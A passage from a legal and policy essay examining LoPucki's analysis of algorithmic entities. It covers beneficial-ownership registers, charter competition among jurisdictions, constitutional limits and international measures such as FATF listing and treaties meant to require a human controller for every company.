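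When an EU company cannot identify a beneficial owner, it names its senior managers instead, so an AE could put forward an obedient manager. Under an EU regulation that applies from July 2027, the company will also have to state that it has no beneficial owner, or that it could not determine one, and justify the statement. This comes closer than the American form to making an AE disclose that no person controls it.

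New York's LLC Transparency Act took effect on 1 January 2026, but it borrows key definitions from the federal Act. When the Treasury narrowed those definitions, New York's law was left covering only LLCs formed abroad. The legislature passed a bill to cover domestic LLCs again, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it in December 2025.

### Cost and privacy

FinCEN estimated that a first report would cost most companies $85.14. The rule covered tens of millions of companies, so the estimated total was $21.7 billion in the first year and $3.3 billion a year after that, plus the cost of updates. The Treasury argued that nearly all small businesses are legitimate and that the benefits did not justify this burden.

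LoPucki had answered an earlier version of the objection. He wrote that the vast majority of entities have a single beneficial owner and few could have more than three, so collecting the names would hardly slow an incorporation. This is a good answer for a new company with one owner, but a weaker one for a company with complicated ownership that must work out who has substantial control and report every change.

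In 2025 FinCEN conceded that its estimates of the information's value had been "partially speculative", and it had no robust figure to replace them. The $85.14 covered only an unverified report. Checking documents and testing claims of control would cost more, but a government could limit this cost by verifying each person once and reusing the result for all of that person's companies.

Business owners in Oregon raised the privacy objection in a lawsuit. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *Judge Refuses to Block Enforcement of New Corporate Transparency Act*, they objected to handing over birth dates, driving licences and Social Security numbers merely because people were associated with a company. The regulation requires a birth date, a home address and an identity document, but not an owner's Social Security number. The plaintiffs also feared that the government would use the data to prosecute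 owners of cannabis businesses that are legal under state law, or to deport immigrants who own companies.

Bloomberg Tax's *Corporate Transparency Act Survives Early Enforcement Challenge* (2024) reported that Judge Michael Simon thought the owners were unlikely to win. According to Mondaq's *District of Oregon Holds Corporate Transparency Act Likely Constitutional, Denies Preliminary Injunction*, he considered fighting money laundering and terrorist financing a significant government interest.

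Closing the register to the public, as the federal Act did, protects owners from stalkers, competitors and curious neighbours. Investigators looking for AEs would lose little, although journalists could no longer search for implausible owners. But a closed register does not help the Oregon plaintiffs, who worried about the government. To address that, lawmakers would have to limit the purposes for which officials may search the register and punish searches for any other purpose.

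## Getting states and countries to act together

A state that required human control and disclosure would bind only the companies it charters, so LoPucki expected little from any legislature acting alone. When Bayern remarked that legislatures could "easily amend" their LLC acts, LoPucki answered that most initiators would then buy a company from some other government.

### Why one government's rule would fail

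LoPucki traces the problem to three principles. An entity can form in any jurisdiction, regardless of where it plans to operate. It can then do business almost anywhere else. Wherever it does business, the entity law of the jurisdiction that chartered it still applies.

Lawyers call the third principle the internal affairs doctrine. In theory it covers only relations among a company's shareholders, directors and officers, and it spares the company from conflicting demands. LoPucki argues that in practice the chartering government decides much more, including who may form a company, what they must disclose and whether a human must take part in running it. Those rules determine whether an algorithmic entity can exist. Other governments cannot undo the chartering government's decision, because the courts of one US state cannot dissolve a company that another state chartered.

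*Opportunism and Internal Affairs* (2018) offers a serious defence of the doctrine. It argues that shares are cheap to sell across state lines, so without the doctrine they would end up in states that gave stockholders strong rights to withdraw capital, even where those rights damaged companies as a whole. But a dyad has no outside stockholders to restrain, so a lawmaker could accept this defence and still let other states ask whether a human controls the company.

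### Moving a company

A company that already exists can also leave a jurisdiction that turns hostile. LoPucki describes four methods, none of which requires it to move its property or operations:

- In an asset sale, the company forms a second company in the new jurisdiction, transfers everything to it and dissolves.
- In a merger, it combines with a company in the new jurisdiction, which survives.
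- In a conversion, it files papers and becomes a company of the new jurisdiction, while remaining the same legal entity.
- In the kind of domestication that Delaware and Nevada offer, a company from outside the United States adds a local charter and keeps its original one. It can later drop either.

LoPucki checked these methods in the eight foreign jurisdictions he had surveyed on human directors. Six of them let companies move both in and out by at least one method. Japan and China allowed none, and domestication was unavailable in all eight. Ras Al Khaimah, one of the six, is less certain, because LoPucki found no ban on asset sales there and inferred that they are permitted. The law has also changed since then. For example, Britain left the European scheme for cross-border mergers after Brexit.

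A legislature could make it harder for an entity to leave by requiring a verified human controller to sign any merger or conversion. Asset sales would be much harder to police, because they may leave no public record and a government could not ban them without banning ordinary sales of businesses. For the entity, their main drawbacks are tax bills and contracts that are difficult to transfer.

### How many holdouts it takes

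In LoPucki's example, ten jurisdictions are each 90 per cent likely to ban algorithmic entities. The chance that at least one does not depends on how the governments influence one another.

| How the ten governments decide | Average number of holdouts | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| All ten always make the same choice | 1 | 10% |
| Each decides independently | 1 | 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65% |
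| Exactly one always stays out | 1 | 100% |

In the first case, there is a 90 per cent chance that all ten ban AEs and a 10 per cent chance that none does. Legislatures come closer to this case when they copy model statutes or follow international standards. The third case could arise if each new ban made the remaining market more valuable to a government willing to serve it. LoPucki's example does not include this effect, but his account of how governments sell charters implies it.

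If 200 jurisdictions decided independently, and each had a 99 per cent chance of banning algorithmic entities, there would still be about an 87 per cent chance of at least one holdout (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). A plan that needs every government to agree will therefore probably fail. Other governments would have to make a holdout's charters less useful.

### Charter competition

Charter competition is the rivalry among governments to sell charters by offering attractive entity law. In *Corporate Charter Competition*, LoPucki argued that it is "capable of generating only one result: deregulation". Corporations choose the states that regulate them least, so states cut their rules to attract them. Voters cannot easily bring the rules back, because the corporations can leave. In a summary for Columbia Law School's Blue Sky Blog, he called ending the competition a "near-impossible" political task.

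Delaware has the most to lose. LoPucki put its income from entities at 27 per cent of the state budget in 2004, and the share is now about 30 per cent. In May 2026 the state's official forecasting council expected about $2.08 billion from franchise taxes, LLC and partnership taxes and business fees in the fiscal year ending that June (DEFAC 2026). Figures in *Delaware Budget*, from the association of state budget officers (NASBO), imply general revenue of about $6.9 billion for the same year.

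A human-control rule would threaten only a small part of that income. The Delaware Department of State's *DOS Incorporation Report* (2026) counted 2,287,728 entities in 2025, of which 80 per cent were LLCs and limited partnerships. These pay an average of roughly $314 a year in tax, so losing 1 per cent of them would cost Delaware less than $6 million. LoPucki explains resistance better: most states compete to look friendly to business, so a state might reject even a rule that would cost it little if adopting it would hurt that image.

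Roberta Romano, a Yale law professor, views the same competition more favorably. In a 1993 book she called it "the genius of American corporate law", since states that want the revenue have to pay attention to investors and keep their codes up to date. In 2005 she warned that policymakers would be "imprudent" to overlook this experience. She agrees with LoPucki about how the competition works. He quotes her as writing that for a corporate law to be truly mandatory, all fifty states and the District of Columbia would have to adopt it, because firms can move.

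Romano's defence of competition depends on consent, because investors choose which shares to buy and participation in a firm is voluntary. Someone injured by an AE made no such choice. Even if Romano is right about investors, competition could still produce bad rules about who may control a company.

In *The Myth of State Competition in Corporate Law*, Kahan and Kamar (2002) argued that states barely compete for incorporations, because no state except Delaware stands to gain meaningful tax revenue or legal business from chartering firms. LoPucki replied that other states had captured 19 per cent of the market for public companies. If Kahan and Kamar are right, most states have little financial reason to oppose a human-control rule, but an initiator would need only one jurisdiction willing to charter the entity.

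The dispute is mostly about public companies, and LoPucki limited *Corporate Charter Competition* to them because nearly all the evidence was about them. An algorithmic entity would more likely be a small LLC, so his conclusions may not apply to it.

### Delaware, Texas and Nevada since 2024

Tesla moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, after a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package. In March 2025 Delaware made it harder for shareholders to challenge deals involving a controlling shareholder. Two months later Texas allowed listed companies to require that shareholders hold a minimum stake, set as high as 3 per cent, before bringing certain lawsuits. Nevada narrowed the duties of controlling shareholders the same year. All three states moved towards less regulation, as LoPucki predicted.

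LoPucki's warning that Delaware's dominance was "at high risk" has less support so far. The state's entity count rose 6 per cent in 2025, and its Secretary of State said in May 2026 that fears of an exodus had eased, according to Spotlight Delaware (2026). The governor's budget proposed raising another $81 million from franchise, LLC and partnership taxes (State of Delaware, *Financial Overview*), which would be unlikely if the state expected businesses to leave.

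However, most of the new entities were LLCs and partnerships, so the total is weak evidence about large corporations. WHYY's *Delaware officials present updated corporate franchise numbers for the first time* reported that officials had also gone two years without updating their franchise numbers. In June, DEFAC expected corporate franchise tax to grow by only 0.4 per cent in the next fiscal year.

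Delaware's draft bill on AI-run companies fits LoPucki's theory in one respect, because its backers warn that a ban would send the business offshore. But the bill would impose more conditions on an AI company than Delaware imposes on an ordinary LLC.

The Corporate Transparency Act is harder to reconcile with LoPucki's claim that the system can only deregulate. He had described an earlier version as the first step towards killing the industry in anonymous companies. Yet the number of Delaware entities grew by about 4 per cent in 2024, when new companies had to report their owners to the federal government. Nobody verified the reports, so this is weak evidence about the effects of a strict law, but it does suggest that a duty covering every state need not drive customers away from any one of them. Recent events therefore support LoPucki's prediction about shareholder lawsuits better than his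 claim about deregulation.

### A federal rule

LoPucki concludes that effective reform requires governments to end the competition to sell charters. In *Algorithmic Entities* he does not propose federal incorporation or any other replacement for state charters.

*Corporate Chartering and Federalism* compares free incorporation with two alternatives. Under the "real seat" doctrine, a company must get its charter where it has its principal place of business. Under federal chartering, the national government issues the charter. A real-seat rule works for a firm with a head office, but a program running on rented servers in several countries may not have one.

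Congress can charter corporations and override Delaware law, according to Simmons (2021) in *The Federal Option*, but it has not adopted a general chartering law in more than 200 years of debate. Hutchison (2017), in the *Columbia Business Law Review*, says past bills failed because of conflicts among their supporters.

A narrower law would leave chartering to the states but require every entity to have a verified human controller. Congress has set national minimums before. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 led to a requirement that companies listed on US stock exchanges have independent audit committees, whichever state chartered them. A national rule would stop states from competing for charters by not requiring human control, though they could still compete on other terms and entities could still be chartered abroad. The law should not give the Treasury broad power to grant exemptions, because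 the Treasury used such a power to exempt domestic companies from the Corporate Transparency Act.

### Conditions on doing business

LoPucki accepts that a government can set conditions for companies chartered elsewhere that operate on its territory, and can seize their local assets to enforce those conditions. But he found that governments seldom use this power to regulate entities. US states generally require an outside company only to register, name an agent to receive legal papers and pay a fee.

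California, Japan and India apply some of their own company law to companies incorporated elsewhere but based mainly within their borders. LoPucki thinks an algorithmic entity could ignore such rules. If a Delaware corporation operated only in California, California law would govern its shareholder meetings and director elections, but these do not matter when an algorithm makes the decisions. Delaware would still decide whether the company had to disclose its owners.

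That is a good objection to California's current rules, but California could change them. It could require any company that wants to own land, employ people or sue in its courts to name a human who can stop its software. Since 2022, Britain has imposed a similar condition on overseas entities that own land there, which must register their beneficial owners or face restrictions on selling or mortgaging the property.

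An online algorithmic entity that accepts only cryptocurrency might avoid all of these conditions, but it would give up most of what LoPucki says an algorithm gains from having a company, such as leases, bank accounts and access to courts. For a lawmaker who cannot get every government to agree, such conditions are the most promising option because they make a charter from a holdout government less valuable without needing that government's consent.

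European law limits what one country can do alone. In *Centros* (1999), the European Court of Justice held that Denmark could not refuse to register a branch of a British company that did no business in Britain, even though its owners had chosen Britain to avoid Danish capital rules. A member state that required companies from other member states to have human control could face the same objection, so the European Union would probably have to legislate for all its members. LoPucki thinks a US–German treaty probably gives Delaware companies similar protection in Germany.

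### Constitutional obstacles

LoPucki lists several constitutional doctrines that AEs could use against American regulation.

The dormant Commerce Clause stops states, but not Congress, from interfering with interstate commerce. A state rule that burdened only companies from other states would be vulnerable to challenge. It would be safer if it treated local and outside companies alike, especially since *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork sales despite its effects on farmers elsewhere.

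Equal protection is a weaker obstacle. Corporations can invoke it, but courts usually accept a difference in treatment if the state has a rational reason. The state probably has one if no one can be held responsible for a company's crimes.

The internal affairs doctrine is more troublesome. LoPucki writes that the US Supreme Court has come "perilously close" to making it a constitutional requirement. Delaware's Supreme Court did treat it as one in *McDermott v. Lewis* (1987). The court let a Delaware subsidiary vote shares in its Panamanian parent, as Panamanian law allowed, and said that applying Delaware's ban on such voting would be unconstitutional.

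The doctrine's limits are still unsettled. Manesh (2020) examined a California law that required women on the boards of all public corporations headquartered in the state, including those chartered elsewhere. A state judge struck down the law in 2022 because it classified directors by sex, so the ruling left open whether California may regulate the boards of companies chartered elsewhere. A state would have a stronger legal case for refusing to register a company without a human controller than for trying to change the company's governance.

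LoPucki notes that when the Supreme Court protected corporate political spending in *Citizens United*, it expected the public to know who was spending, but donors have since hidden behind layers of entities. A court could decline to extend that protection to an algorithmic entity, because *Citizens United* defended corporate speech partly as the speech of associations of citizens, and an algorithmic entity has no citizens in it. But that argument would help only if officials could tell which spenders were algorithmic entities.

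### Pressure through banks

FATF cannot make law, but it evaluates countries and publishes lists of those with serious weaknesses. Banks elsewhere may then examine customers from a listed country more closely, and that country loses business as a result. FATF listed the Cayman Islands in 2021 and the United Arab Emirates in 2022, and removed both after they strengthened their controls. LoPucki's survey lists both as places with the two company types most open to algorithmic control.

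This kind of pressure works less well on large countries. In 2016 FATF called American measures against the misuse of companies "inadequate" and found "serious gaps", as LoPucki reports, yet it did not put the United States on its list. FATF raised the country's rating on company ownership in 2024, after the Corporate Transparency Act took effect, but the Treasury exempted domestic companies from the act's reporting requirements the following year.

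The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) would also have to drop its assumption that a human always controls a company. It could tell its members to make banks refuse accounts to any company that cannot identify a person able to overrule its software. A state or country that held out could still sell charters, but the companies it chartered would struggle to use the banking system.

A treaty could work in a similar way. The global minimum tax that more than 130 countries agreed to in 2021 lets participating countries collect some of the tax that a low-tax country does not collect. A treaty on human control could commit its members to refuse registration and banking to companies without a human controller, wherever they were formed. Signing up the main commercial countries would matter more than signing up every small jurisdiction that sells charters.

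### Tracing money in real time

LoPucki's fourth change concerns money that has already moved. He writes that international cooperation would have to be "automated and capable of tracing in real time", and that this would mean modifying treaties. He does not explain who would run the system, what data it would use or when it could freeze a payment.

Without such a system, police tracing layers of ownership abroad must send a new request to each country in turn, while an algorithmic entity could keep sending its money onward.

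An automated system would need an identifier that stayed with the money from one bank to the next, and a treaty allowing investigators to trace the money without a new request at each border. Part of this already exists, because FATF tells banks to send the names of the payer and recipient with international transfers. In 2019 it extended the rule to businesses that handle cryptocurrency, but the rule does not cover transfers between two private digital wallets when no such business is involved.

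Tracing also depends on LoPucki's third change. If the payer is a company and no register shows who controls it, even a perfect record of its payments identifies only a company. Linking the payment record to a verified register would solve this, but it would also let governments monitor the finances of ordinary people and businesses in real time. A treaty would need to say what suspicion justifies a search, who approves it and how people can recover money frozen by mistake. LoPucki does not say how his tracing system would comply with privacy laws.
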